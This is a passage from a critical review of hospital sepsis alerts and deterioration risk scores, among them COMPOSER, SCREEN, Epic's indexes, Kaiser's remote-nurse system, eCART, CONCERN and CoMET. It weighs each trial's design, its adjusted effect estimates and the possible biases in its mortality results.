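Boussina and colleagues compared 5,065 sepsis patients from the 23 months before the launch with 1,152 from the five months after. They also used a statistical model to estimate what would have happened in those five months without the alert, accounting for the season, patient numbers, COVID-19 infections, patients' other illnesses and earlier trends. The sepsis bundle in the table is a set of tests and treatments that patients with sepsis should receive within fixed times.

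| | Before | Expected without the alert | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Received the full sepsis bundle | 48.3% | 48.4% | 53.4% |
| Received antibiotics on time | 82.8% | 82.8% | 84.6% |
| Received enough fluid on time, if in shock or with low blood pressure | 54.2% | 53.9% | 59.3% |
| Moved to intensive care | 32.6% | 32.5% | 31.8% |

The reported fall in mortality of 1.9 percentage points (a 17% relative reduction, or 22 more survivors) is the difference between the 11.4% predicted without the alert and the 9.5% observed. Mortality actually fell by 0.8 points, or about nine patients, so more than half of the estimated benefit depends on the prediction that deaths would otherwise have risen. That prediction is plausible because the alert ran mostly in winter, when sepsis outcomes are worse. But the confidence interval for the benefit runs from 0.3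 to 3.5 points, and mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. The evidence that treatment improved is stronger, because the predicted treatment rates were almost the same as the earlier ones.

As with Epic's alerts, the alert could also have changed who counted as having sepsis, because the study's definition required a blood culture and at least four days of antibiotics. The departments recorded 7.2 sepsis patients a day before the launch and 7.9 after it. A change in who was counted is unlikely to explain much of the fall in deaths, because winter may explain the increase in patients and the two groups had similar organ failure scores and lactate levels when sepsis began.

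Boussina and colleagues suggest that the messages to doctors saved lives by speeding up antibiotics. Patients whose nurses chose to notify a doctor got antibiotics about 20 hours sooner than patients whose alerts went unanswered, after adjustment for age, illness and other factors. But antibiotics also came about 19 hours sooner when the nurse answered that tests or treatment were already in progress, which the alert had not started. The nurse's answer may therefore mostly separate patients with obvious sepsis from the rest. These figures do not support Taj and colleagues' statement that treatment was faster only for alerts that nurses passed on.

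The study did not cover patients who triggered an alert but did not have sepsis, so it cannot show how many of them received unnecessary antibiotics.

### The Saudi stepped-wedge trial

A randomised trial gives a fairer comparison because chance decides who gets the alert. The largest trial of a sepsis alert, SCREEN, took place at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia from October 2019 to July 2021. Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues report results for 60,055 patients in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (2024). The alert used no machine learning. It appeared when a patient had at least two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and a changed mental state.

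The trial had a stepped-wedge design. The alert ran silently on all 45 wards at first, and then the wards switched to visible alerts in random order, five at a time. Visible alerts went to the patient's nurse and doctor. According to NEJM Clinician, the hospitals trained staff in how to respond and expected them to acknowledge and document each alert. A summary by Critical Care Reviews gives acknowledgement rates of 73% for nurses and 72% for doctors. Both rates were about 12% on wards where alerts were supposed to be silent, probably because some patients moved between wards or were on a ward when it switched.

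Alerts occurred for 14.6% of patients on wards with visible alerts and 17.6% on wards with silent ones. Within 12 hours, staff on the visible-alert wards had tested lactate in 14.2% of the patients with alerts, compared with 10.3% on the silent-alert wards, and had given intravenous fluids to 14.4%, compared with 6.8%. Over the whole ward stay, 80.8% of patients with visible alerts started new antibiotics, compared with 72.2% of those with silent ones. These are raw percentages, and the patients differed in other ways, but a gap of nearly nine points suggests that the visible alerts increased antibiotic use. The increase was too small to show up across all 60,055 patients, who averaged about 84 days without antibiotics in both groups.

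Mortality is harder to interpret. In the table, the last column applies each adjusted ratio to the rate without visible alerts.

| | Visible alerts | Silent alerts | Adjusted ratio (95% confidence interval) | Approximate change per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital within 90 days | 3.2% | 3.1% | 0.85 (0.77–0.93) | 5 fewer |
| Needed drugs to raise blood pressure | 2.9% | 2.8% | 0.86 (0.78–0.94) | 4 fewer |
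| New drug-resistant bacteria | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.88 (0.78–0.99) | 2 fewer |
| Started dialysis or similar treatment | 4.5% | 3.6% | 1.20 (1.11–1.31) | 7 more |
| Emergency call for cardiac arrest | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.24 (1.02–1.50) | 1 or 2 more |
| New *C. difficile* infection | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.30 (1.03–1.65) | 1 more |

The raw death rates are almost identical, and the 15% reduction appears only after adjustment. Adjustment makes sense because most of the silent period in a stepped-wedge trial comes early and most of the visible period comes late, and this trial ran through the COVID-19 pandemic. At admission, 11.8% of patients in the visible group had COVID-19, compared with 5.2% in the silent group. An analysis that allows for time relies on comparing wards that had switched with wards that had not yet switched in the same months. The size of the estimated benefit therefore depends on how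 well the statistical model separates the effect of the alert from the effect of the pandemic.

A 15% reduction in mortality is also large for an alert that only about one patient in seven triggered. If the alert could save only those patients, their mortality would have to fall by at least 15%, and by more if any of the other patients died.

The adjusted harms come from the same kind of analysis as the adjusted fall in deaths, so anyone who accepts the fall in deaths should take the harms seriously too. *C. difficile* is a gut infection that often follows antibiotic treatment, so an increase would fit with the extra prescribing, although the fall in resistant bacteria does not. It is also odd that cardiac arrest calls rose while deaths fell. The adjustment may not have removed all the differences between the earlier and later patients.

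### The Thai trial

In a smaller trial in Thailand, Kijpaisalratana and colleagues (2024) tested a machine-learning alert in one hospital's emergency department. Taj and colleagues describe the trial's design. The researchers randomised clinical shifts, and the alert appeared on a display that all staff could see. The analysis covered 574 patients with sepsis.

| | Machine-learning alert | Comparison group |
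|---|---|---|
| Patients | 256 | 318 |
| Antibiotics within one hour | 68.4% | 60.1% |
| Antibiotics within three hours | 94.5% | 89.0% |
| Median time from triage to antibiotics | 46 minutes | 50 minutes |

The median patient got antibiotics only four minutes sooner, which is unlikely to change many outcomes. The alert may have helped more with the slowest cases, since the share of patients still waiting after three hours fell from 11.0% to 5.5%. The trial was too small to show whether the alert reduced deaths. The analysis covered only patients with sepsis, so it can't show how many patients without sepsis received unnecessary antibiotics. Taj and colleagues have some concerns about bias, partly because the two groups were unequal in size and staff knew which shifts had the alert.

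Reviewers disagree about the comparison group. Taj and colleagues say the comparison shifts had a conventional rule-based alert, while *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (Al-Juhani, Desoky and colleagues, 2025) describes them as standard care. If both groups had an alert, the trial is a rare test of whether a better model speeds up treatment. Otherwise, the improvement could have come from having any alert at all.

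### The model's share of the credit

SCREEN's adjusted relative reduction in deaths was 15%, close to the 17% reported for COMPOSER and the 18.7% for TREWS. The figures are not directly comparable, because SCREEN counted deaths among all ward patients and the other two studies counted only deaths among patients with sepsis. Still, SCREEN achieved a similar reduction with a simple rule whose alerts trained staff had to acknowledge, which makes it harder to attribute the benefits seen with COMPOSER and TREWS to machine learning.

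A second randomised study (Tarabichi and colleagues, 2022) also suggests that the response to an alert matters. It tested Epic's sepsis model, which had performed poorly in Michigan, in 598 emergency patients with sepsis at one American hospital. For half of them, the record showed doctors a flag that did not interrupt them, and the software automatically messaged a pharmacist. These patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others, and spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital (a median of 24.1 days compared with 22.5). Taj and colleagues rate the trial at low risk of bias. A before-and-after study cited by Dutta and colleagues also found signs of benefit from Epic's alerts. Because the flag and the pharmacist's message were introduced together, the trial cannot show which of them helped.

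The same problem affects sepsis screening without a software model. *Impact of manual sepsis screening in hospitalized adult patients* (2026) reviews studies in which nurses or other staff checked patients against a list of signs. In 11 of them, hospitals introduced the screening together with other changes, most often a new sepsis treatment protocol. San Diego also spent six months preparing staff for COMPOSER and gave nurses frequent feedback after the launch. Boussina and colleagues accept that this attention may have improved care and that the effect might fade.

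A more accurate model can still help by limiting alert fatigue. Clinicians at the first TREWS hospital said they had stopped trusting the old alert because it was repeatedly wrong. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, describes clinicians' involvement in the design as a major reason TREWS had better results than Epic's system, but accepts that the two systems differ in too many ways to name a single cause.

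A trial could randomly assign wards to alerts from a simple rule or a learned model, with or without requiring a clinician to answer them. Comparing the four groups would separate the effect of the model from the effect of the required answer. None of the nine studies in Taj and colleagues' review had this design. Their search ran to 31 May 2026 and found no eligible study published that year.

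## Deterioration scores sent to a response team

Unlike a sepsis alert, which points a clinician towards one disease, a deterioration score indicates only that a patient may soon need intensive care or die, so whoever receives the alert must also work out why. Three American hospital groups have given this job to different people. At Kaiser Permanente in northern California, nurses working remotely read the patient's record before anyone contacts the ward. At Stanford Hospital, the alert goes to the patient's own nurse and doctor. At RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey, it goes straight to the rapid response team.

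| | Kaiser Permanente | Stanford | RWJBarnabas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Advance Alert Monitor, hourly | Epic Deterioration Index, every 15 minutes | Epic Deterioration Index, every 15 minutes |
| Alert threshold | 8% risk of deterioration within 12 hours | 65 out of 100 | 60 out of 100 |
| First recipient | Remote nurse | Patient's nurse and doctor | Rapid response team |
| Expected response | Review the record, then call the hospital's response nurse | Meet and work through a checklist | Assess the patient at the bedside |
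| Study design | Staggered rollout at 19 hospitals | Patients just above the threshold compared with those just below | Before and after at 11 hospitals |
| Main result | 15.8% died within 30 days with alerts, 20.4% without | Emergency calls, transfers and arrests 10.4 points lower | 23.1% died in hospital before, 18.6% after |

### Kaiser's remote nurses

*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar et al., 2020) describes the Advance Alert Monitor, which estimates the risk that a ward patient will die on the ward or need an unplanned transfer to intensive care in the next 12 hours. At the 8% threshold, it sends about one new alert a day for every 35 patients, with a sensitivity of 49%.

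By the C/(B + C) rule, a threshold of 8% makes sense if the benefit of a true alert is 11.5 times the harm of a false one. At Kaiser, ward staff never see the score, and a false alert may take up only a remote nurse's time, which keeps that harm low. According to the Kaiser Permanente Division of Research, the remote nurse uses the patient's record to judge whether anyone needs to go to the bedside. If so, she contacts the hospital's rapid response nurse, who assesses the patient and calls the patient's doctor. The doctor can arrange a transfer to intensive care, an urgent palliative care consultation, or both. The remote nurse then checks that the hospital follows the agreed steps.

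A weakness of this screening is that the remote nurse relies on the same record as the software. If the last recorded breathing rate is six hours old, the nurse can't tell from it how the patient is breathing now.

Kaiser turned the system on at 19 hospitals, one after another, between August 2016 and February 2019. Escobar and colleagues compared 15,487 hospitalisations in which a patient reached the threshold with live alerts and 28,462 in which a patient reached it without them. After adjustment, patients with live alerts were 16% less likely to die within 30 days (relative risk 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90). The unadjusted reduction was about 23%, but most of the comparison patients came from earlier years, and the researchers allowed for changes in mortality over time.

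Escobar and colleagues could not find out how the alerts saved lives. Treatments, vital sign measurements and decisions about resuscitation hardly differed between the two groups. They accept that a broader change in the hospitals' culture may explain the result. Mortality barely changed among patients who never reached the threshold (relative risk 0.97, 0.93 to 1.02), which counts against that explanation. But these patients were much less ill, and better care for the very sick might not have affected them.

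### Stanford's joint assessment

The Epic Deterioration Index turns 31 items from the electronic health record into a score from 0 to 100. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (Byrd, Southwell and colleagues, 2023) reports that hundreds of hospitals have adopted the index since 2017 and that the best score for triggering a response remains unclear. Some hospitals, including a group in Minnesota, have shown the score as a passive display.

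Stanford set the alert threshold at 65 after testing the index on its own patients. At that threshold, about 20% of alerts correctly predicted deterioration, and the index flagged about 20% of deteriorations. After an alert, the patient's nurse and doctor were to meet, go through a checklist of possible causes and consider preventive steps. The alert did not require any particular treatment.

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a regression discontinuity design. A patient whose highest score is 64.8 is probably much like one whose highest score is 65.1, but only the second triggers an alert. If patients just above 65 do clearly better than those just below, the alert is the likely reason. The researchers analyzed patients who scored within seven points of 65, about 960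 of the 9,938 admitted to four medical units in 2021 and 2022. They fitted a line to the outcomes on each side of the threshold and measured the gap between the lines at 65.

The share of patients who had a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest was 10.4 percentage points lower with the alert (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). When Gallo and colleagues repeated the analysis on patients whose scores triggered no live alerts, they found no such difference, which makes it less likely that something else about a score of 65 explains the result.

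The estimate is still imprecise. When the researchers included patients more than nine points from the threshold, the confidence interval contained zero. They found almost no difference in deaths (0.4 points), but too few patients died to rule out a moderate benefit or harm.

Calls to the response team could fall even if patients are no healthier, because a nurse and doctor who have just agreed on a plan have less reason to call. Transfers to intensive care are a better sign of how ill patients became. These were 7.5 points lower, but that difference could be due to chance. Stanford's study counts fewer response team calls as a success, while the RWJBarnabas study counts more calls as a sign that the alerts are working.

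### Straight to the team at RWJBarnabas

RWJBarnabas began testing the index at its main teaching hospital in 2023. According to the 2024 account in Becker's Hospital Review, staff first checked how often the index would alert and adjusted it because it was too sensitive. They settled on three bands: green below about 30, yellow up to 59 and red from 60. They decided to send red alerts to the response team because they thought going through the bedside nurse or attending doctor would add work and delay. Team members get a text message with the main reason for the alert.

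According to Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, the system withholds these messages for patients who are already receiving intensive care or comfort care, and for those who have had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours. The intensive care and comfort care rules remove alerts that the team could do little with, but the six-hour rule is riskier. If the woman on the surgical ward triggers a sepsis alert at 6 a.m. that goes to a busy ward nurse, and her deterioration score passes 60 at 8 a.m., the response team would get no message from the index until noon.

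Thomas Nahass and colleagues published the results in *NEJM AI* in July 2026. At 11 hospitals, they compared patients who scored 60 or more before the system went live with patients who did so afterward.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients scoring 60 or more | 10,803 | 12,329 |
| Died in hospital | 23.1% | 18.6% |
| Had a rapid response team activation | 25.3% | 37.5% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds ratio for death was 0.82. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly, according to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*.

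Pennic describes this as an 18% reduction in mortality, but an odds ratio of 0.82 is an 18% reduction in the odds of death. A death rate of 23.1% means odds of 0.231 / 0.769, or 0.300. Multiplying those odds by 0.82 gives 0.246, or a death rate of about 19.8%. The adjusted fall is therefore about 3.3 percentage points, a relative reduction of about 14%. The raw fall was 4.5 points, so roughly a quarter of it seems to reflect patients who were at lower risk to begin with.

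The share of patients with a team activation rose by 12.2 points. If those extra activations alone caused even a 3.3-point fall in deaths, more than one in four of them saved a life. That seems too high for visits that often consist of giving fluids or oxygen. Some of the benefit may have come from earlier visits to patients whom the team would have seen anyway, and some from other changes in the hospitals.

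Nahass and colleagues tested for hospital-wide changes by looking at patients who scored 55 to 59, just too low for a red alert. These patients' adjusted odds of death barely changed (odds ratio 0.99). If better nursing, newer drugs or the end of a bad winter had lowered mortality among all seriously ill patients, mortality should have fallen in this group too.

The comparison also makes it unlikely that more frequent measurement explains much of the result. If staff began taking readings more often, more patients with mild illness would briefly reach 60 and join the high-risk group, lowering its death rate even if nobody lived longer. But those patients would mostly come from the top of the 55-to-59 band, so the death rate in that band should also have fallen as it lost its sickest members, and it did not.

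The comparison cannot rule out the effect of other changes that mainly affected patients who scored above 60, the most important being changes to the response team. In Southwick (2026), *Using AI to find patients who are getting sicker quicker*, Andy Anderson, the group's chief medical officer and a co-author of the study, says the project showed the need to standardise the teams and have a full one available 24 hours a day. A better-staffed team would help the sickest patients most, even if ward nurses decided on their own when to call it. Rutgers Health reports that the researchers also credit staff training and greater awareness among clinicians.

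The study also cannot rule out a change in where patients died, because it counted only deaths in hospital. A patient who went to a hospice and died there the next day would count as a survivor. Response teams do affect decisions about end-of-life care. *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017) studied automated alerts to a response team on two ward areas of a British hospital. Deaths fell from 173 to 147, but the number of patients with orders not to attempt resuscitation rose from 99 to 135. Kaiser's study avoids this problem by counting all deaths within 30 days of the alert.

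An analysis like Stanford's would separate the alert's effect from that of most of these other changes by comparing patients who peaked at 59 and 60 after the rollout, when both had the same teams and trained staff. An older randomised trial by Kollef and colleagues (2014) also sent automated alerts to a rapid response team. According to Escobar and colleagues, patients with alerts had shorter stays, but the trial found no change in deaths or transfers to intensive care. It was much smaller than the RWJBarnabas study, so it could have missed a modest benefit. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026), a summary for doctors, calls the RWJBarnabas evidence "good" but describes the link with lower mortality only as an association.

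### eCART and the Epic index

*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 hospital stays at seven Yale New Haven hospitals between 2019 and 2023. In 4.6% of the stays, the patient went from a ward to intensive care or died on a ward. The most accurate score was eCART, a machine-learning model that uses trends as well as current readings, such as the highest breathing rate in the past 24 hours. Its AUC was 0.895, compared with 0.829 for the original NEWS and 0.808 for the Epic index.

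The researchers matched the scores at two levels of risk, based on NEWS totals of 5 and 7.

| Score and threshold | Patients with an alert | Deteriorations caught | Alerted patients who deteriorated | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART, 94 | 20.3% | 83.8% | 19% | 22 hours |
| NEWS, 5 | 31.8% | 84.2% | 12% | 31 hours |
| Epic index, 41 | 33.5% | 82.0% | 11% | 31 hours |
| eCART, 97 | 12.9% | 76.1% | 27% | 11 hours |
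| NEWS, 7 | 14.2% | 67.3% | 22% | 8 hours |
| Epic index, 54 | 10.5% | 53.7% | 24% | 1 hour |

At the lower thresholds, eCART caught 304 more deteriorations than the Epic index and flagged 47,710 fewer patients. At the higher thresholds, it caught 3,744 more but also flagged 8,686 more patients, which meant more false alerts. That would still be worthwhile for many hospitals, because about 43% of the net increase in flagged patients deteriorated.

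The Epic index's median lead time of one hour makes it look slower than it was. Edelson and colleagues measured the time from the first alert to the transfer or death, and they counted every missed deterioration as zero hours. The index missed 46% of deteriorations at a threshold of 54, so nearly half of the values behind that median were zero. When it did alert, it usually gave much more than an hour's notice.

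Edelson and Churpek have a financial interest in the result, since both hold a patent for eCART, and Edelson also has equity in AgileMD, the company that sells it. The method may also have favoured eCART, because the researchers calculated its scores from old records, while the Epic scores came from live use. Some clinicians could see the Epic score, so alerts that led to successful treatment may have counted as false. The results were similar at hospitals with and without phone alerts, which suggests this had little effect. In two of three earlier studies, the Epic index appeared to do better than NEWS, so it may not rank second to last outside Yale.

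### Better outcomes with a weaker score

At Yale, the Epic index would have caught 54% of deteriorations at a threshold of 54 and 30% at Stanford's threshold of 65. If it performed similarly in New Jersey, it would miss between 46% and 70% of them at RWJBarnabas's threshold of 60. The fall in mortality at RWJBarnabas is compatible with that many misses, because the main analysis included only patients whose scores had reached 60. A patient who went into cardiac arrest with a score of 40 would not appear in it.

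Like a stricter threshold, a weaker score can help more patients if staff respond to it more reliably. If a score catches 40 of 100 deteriorating patients and a dedicated team promptly sees 80% of those, 32 patients get prompt attention. If a better score catches 76 but busy ward staff promptly see only 40% of them, about 30 do.

The Yale Daily News reported in 2024 that Yale staff had responded inconsistently to alerts from the Rothman Index, another commercial score, and that this was one reason for comparing the alternatives. Deborah Rhodes, Yale New Haven's chief quality officer and one of the researchers, said the value of any such tool depends on the process and training around it. Yale has since adopted eCART, along with standard steps for responding to its alerts. Stephen O'Mahony, an RWJBarnabas executive, likewise credits the fall in deaths to "the partnership around the algorithm".

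Accuracy still matters. A team that responds well to the Epic index could probably help more patients if it were also alerted to the ones the index misses. Some evidence suggests that eCART changes care too. Edelson and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Winslow and colleagues of an earlier version, in which mortality fell among high-risk patients, nurses rechecked vital signs more often, and patients moved to intensive care earlier. Kaiser's study found a similar association with mortality but no such changes in treatment. A hospital group could find out which score helps patients more by giving the same response team eCART alerts at some hospitals and Epic alerts at others.

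### Staffing each route

Kaiser's system needs rapid response nurses on duty around the clock at each hospital, with no regular patients of their own, and remote nurses at additional cost. About 44,000 hospitalisations reached the threshold at the 19 hospitals in 43 months, or about 34 a day, fewer than two per hospital. Covering one remote post at all hours takes more than four full-time nurses, since a week has 168 hours. A single hospital would pay them to review a few records a day, but Kaiser shares the team among 21 hospitals. Escobar and colleagues accept that many hospitals could not afford to copy this system.

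Stanford needed no new staff positions. The 771 patients with a score of 65 or more averaged just over one a day across its units. However, each alert takes a nurse and a doctor away from their other patients, and the approach works only if the two meet. Escobar and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Bedoya and colleagues in which ward nurses largely ignored automated NEWS alerts and outcomes did not improve.

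At RWJBarnabas, most of the burden falls on the response team. Had the activation rate stayed at 25.3%, the team would have seen about 1,500 fewer of the 12,329 high-risk patients. RWJBarnabas also has to keep a full team available day and night at hospitals of very different sizes. Chan and colleagues' capacity model implies that a threshold of 60 may suit a large teaching hospital but overload a small community one.

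The Duke Institute for Health Innovation reports that a deterioration score at Duke University Hospital, live since May 2025, sends 8.7 notifications a day to the response team's charge nurse. If every notification led to a 35-minute visit, the median in the Portuguese study of emergency teams, the visits would take about five hours a day. The score sent 3,966 notifications about 1,437 hospital stays, nearly three per stay, so a rule on repeat alerts could change the team's workload as much as a new alert threshold.

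## Risk scores shown without interrupting anyone

A hospital can also show a risk score on screen without alerting anyone. A passive display takes little of clinicians' attention, but it helps only the patients whose scores someone notices. In a randomised trial, a display called CONCERN was followed by a larger relative fall in deaths than studies have reported for TREWS, COMPOSER or Kaiser's remote nurses, all of which prompt someone to respond.

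### What CONCERN reads

Most deterioration scores use the values of vital signs and blood tests. CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs) mainly uses how often and when nurses record information about a patient, treating extra attention as a sign that they are worried.

*Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2024) gives two examples of nurses departing from routine care because of a change in a patient. A nurse who notices subtle changes may take vital signs every two hours when the unit's policy requires them every six. Another nurse may withhold a scheduled dose of metoprolol, a drug that slows the heart, because the patient's heart rate has dropped from its usual level of about 90 to about 60. The software also uses checks made at unusual times and nurses' written notes.

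Suppose the nurse caring for the woman on the surgical ward thinks she looks pale at 2 a.m. and takes two extra sets of readings before the set due at 6. If the readings don't change, her NEWS2 score stays at 2, but CONCERN would count the extra checks and might raise her risk level.

Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues built the CONCERN model from 217,166 hospital stays between 2015 and 2019 (*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, 2024). Every hour, it uses the past 24 hours of records to predict deterioration in the next 24, and shows the result as green, yellow or red. It gives no score during a patient's first day in hospital.

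CONCERN deliberately relies on clinicians' behaviour, although the first Epic Sepsis Model drew criticism for using doctors' treatment decisions as an input. A doctor may not know that a nurse is already worried about a patient. According to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*, staff rarely view the concerns nurses document. *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* (Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues, 2015) reports that nurses often recognise deterioration by intuition instead of routine measurements. *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* notes that they may then have trouble justifying their worry to a colleague while the vital signs are normal.

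A nurse with too many patients may have no time for extra checks, and CONCERN could then show green for someone she is worried about.

### Why it sends no page

The coloured icon appears on the patient list, the first screen staff see when they log in. Every nurse and prescriber on the patient's team can see it. Double-clicking it opens a screen with the factors behind the score, a trend line covering up to 72 hours and a comparison with other patients in the hospital. Clicking a factor brings up its data.

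Rossetti and colleagues wanted the whole team to be aware of the risk, and paging one person would not achieve that. Paging also suits this score badly because a prediction for the next 24 hours seldom requires someone to come within minutes, and a page would often only tell the nurse that she was concerned. The hospitals kept their existing escalation policies during the trial, so a red icon did not oblige anyone to act.

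### The CONCERN trial

The trial took place in two health systems in the north-eastern United States, each with a teaching hospital and a community hospital. The researchers randomly assigned 37 wards and intensive care units to show the icon and 37 to usual care. One system ran the trial for a year from October 2020, and the other for a year from October 2021.

*Nature Medicine* published the results in April 2025. The main result, according to NEJM Clinician, was in-hospital mortality of 0.55% with the display and 0.95% without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. The table shows the counts and adjusted ratios from the 2024 preprint, which covers 60,893 hospital stays.

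| First event of the stay | Display (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) | 0.64 (0.53–0.78) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 (4.4%) | 1,578 (5.7%) | 0.93 (0.86–0.99) |
| Cardiac arrest | 123 (0.4%) | 128 (0.5%) | 0.84 (0.66–1.08) |
| Unplanned move to intensive care | 505 (1.5%) | 377 (1.4%) | 1.25 (1.09–1.43) |
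| Discharge alive | 30,754 (93.1%) | 25,521 (91.6%) | 1.11 (1.09–1.13) |

Patients in the display group also went home sooner, after an average of 6.6 days compared with 7.2. The preprint reports an 11.2% reduction, but its adjusted ratio of 0.914 corresponds to 8.6%, which is consistent with the two averages. Readmissions within 30 days hardly differed.

Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* also reports that CONCERN detected deterioration nearly two days earlier than traditional methods. Rossetti and colleagues take that figure (42 hours) from their earlier research on the model, not from the trial.

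### What the death rates leave out

The five rows of the table add up to the number of stays in each group, so the researchers must have counted each stay once, by its first event. A patient who developed sepsis and then died appears under sepsis. The figures of 0.55% and 0.95% therefore cover only patients who died without first having sepsis, a cardiac arrest or an unplanned move to intensive care. About 2,100 stays in each group had one of those events first, and the preprint does not report how many of those patients died.

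The display group had more transfers to intensive care. A patient who would have died on the ward might instead have been moved to intensive care and died there, which would count as a transfer rather than a death. Dividing the display group's counts by the adjusted ratios gives a rough estimate of 100 fewer deaths and 100 more transfers than expected. This shift could explain part of the fall in deaths, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because nearly every extra patient in intensive care would have had to die.

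The exclusions are a bigger problem. The researchers left out patients in hospice or palliative care, and anyone who had an order for comfort care or against resuscitation or intubation before the first trial event. Excluding patients who arrived with such an order makes sense, but staff could also write one after seeing a red icon. If the patient then died, the death would not be counted in the display group. In the British study by Subbe and colleagues, orders against resuscitation rose after automated alerts began. The CONCERN trial excluded 18,156 stays for all reasons, so 100 additional exclusions among dying patients would be hard to notice.

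Chance differences between the units may also have affected the results. The usual-care group had 12 intensive care units and the display group had nine, and usual-care patients had slightly more long-term illness. Adjusting for these differences barely changed the ratio for deaths, but it removed more than half of the apparent reduction in sepsis.

The confidence interval for deaths is probably too narrow. Rossetti and colleagues randomised 74 units rather than individual patients. Patients on the same unit share staff and often have similar illnesses, which normally makes the result less certain. The researchers say they accounted for this, but the interval is almost exactly as wide as it would be for 446 deaths in a trial that randomised patients individually.

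The trial was unblinded because staff had to see the coloured icon to use it. Unblinding cannot bias the record of who died, but it can affect the other outcomes, since doctors decide who moves to intensive care and the definition of sepsis depends on orders for cultures and antibiotics. The intervention also included presentations, pocket cards and posters about deterioration risk, which may have caused some of the benefit. Other features of the trial would have made any benefit harder to detect. Patients moved between units with and without the display, and a doctor who responded to a yellow icon on one ward may have become more watchful on the next.

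Nurses could also have changed how they documented their work once they knew the documentation affected the score. Rossetti and colleagues had planned for this by allowing model updates every three months. They checked the model's performance at the first site before starting at the second and decided it needed no update.

### Whether an icon could save so many lives

Rossetti and colleagues think CONCERN works by making prescribers aware sooner of what nurses have noticed. A nurse often sees a change in colour or alertness before the patient's blood pressure falls, which is the sign the doctor waits for. When the doctor sees a yellow icon and the reasons for it, she may take the nurse's concern seriously sooner. The patient would then reach intensive care while treatment can still change the outcome, which would explain why transfers rose as deaths fell.

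The additional transfers cannot explain all of the benefit. There were about 100 more transfers and 100 fewer deaths, so almost every additional transfer would have had to save a life. Earlier transfer of patients who would have been transferred anyway could also have helped, as could faster treatment on the ward. The preprint has no data on when treatment began, so neither explanation has been tested.

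A displayed risk score has reduced deaths before. *The principles of whole-hospital predictive analytics monitoring for clinical medicine* (Moorman, 2022) describes a 2011 trial in newborn intensive care, where a monitor displayed a risk score based on subtle changes in heart rate. Among more than 3,000 very small premature babies, mortality was about 20% lower with the display. But the score was mainly a warning of one illness, sepsis, and nurses in these units are always close to the patient.

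A display like CONCERN could plausibly save some lives, because it gives doctors information they would otherwise miss. A one-third reduction in deaths is harder to believe, because it is about twice the reduction reported at Kaiser, where a nurse reviewed each alert and followed it up. The most useful check would be a count of all deaths within 30 days, including those of patients who were given a do-not-resuscitate order during their stay.

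Peter Liu, who reviewed the trial for JournalFeed, was impressed but advised hospitals to increase intensive care capacity before adopting such a system. The trial suggests that demand would rise only slightly, by about three extra transfers per 1,000 stays. Even that could make another patient wait for a bed if the intensive care unit is already full.

### The Virginia trial

The University of Virginia ran another randomised trial of a displayed score, called CoMET. Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2026) published the trial in *Scientific Reports* as *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration*. CoMET relies much less on nurses' behaviour. It combines continuous heart monitoring with laboratory results and vital signs, and updates every 15 minutes.

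*Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2021) describes the design of a trial on an 85-bed heart floor, with rooms divided into 14 clusters. The researchers planned to randomise again which clusters had the display every two months for 20 months. This deals with one weakness of the CONCERN trial, because a room with unusually sick patients does not stay in the same group throughout. But the same nurses and doctors could care for patients in both groups, and anything they learned from the display could affect how they treated patients in rooms without it.

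The main outcome was the number of hours in the first 21 days without an emergency transfer, emergency surgery or intubation, cardiac arrest or death. A patient who went home without an event scored the full 504 hours. A patient who died scored zero, even if they reached intensive care first, whereas the CONCERN trial counted only first events.

The Virginia display was less passive than CONCERN's. Screens in the hall and at the central station showed the scores, nurses reviewed them when they took vital signs, and research coordinators brought them up on ward rounds. If a score rose by two or more within three hours, the guidelines suggested that a nurse assess the patient and consider telling a doctor. Nurses were not required to respond. Keim-Malpass and colleagues expected each nurse to see such a rise about once every three shifts. Because coordinators prompted discussion of the scores,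 the trial tests the display combined with extra staff support that most hospitals could not afford.

The score seems to predict deterioration accurately. AONL's *AI tool shows promise in predicting deteriorating patient condition*, a summary for nurse leaders, reports that it did so across more than 10,400 patient visits, especially when the cause was respiratory, and that it remained accurate even though clinical practice had changed since its development. This does not show that patients were better off with the score displayed.

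### Minnesota's passive icons

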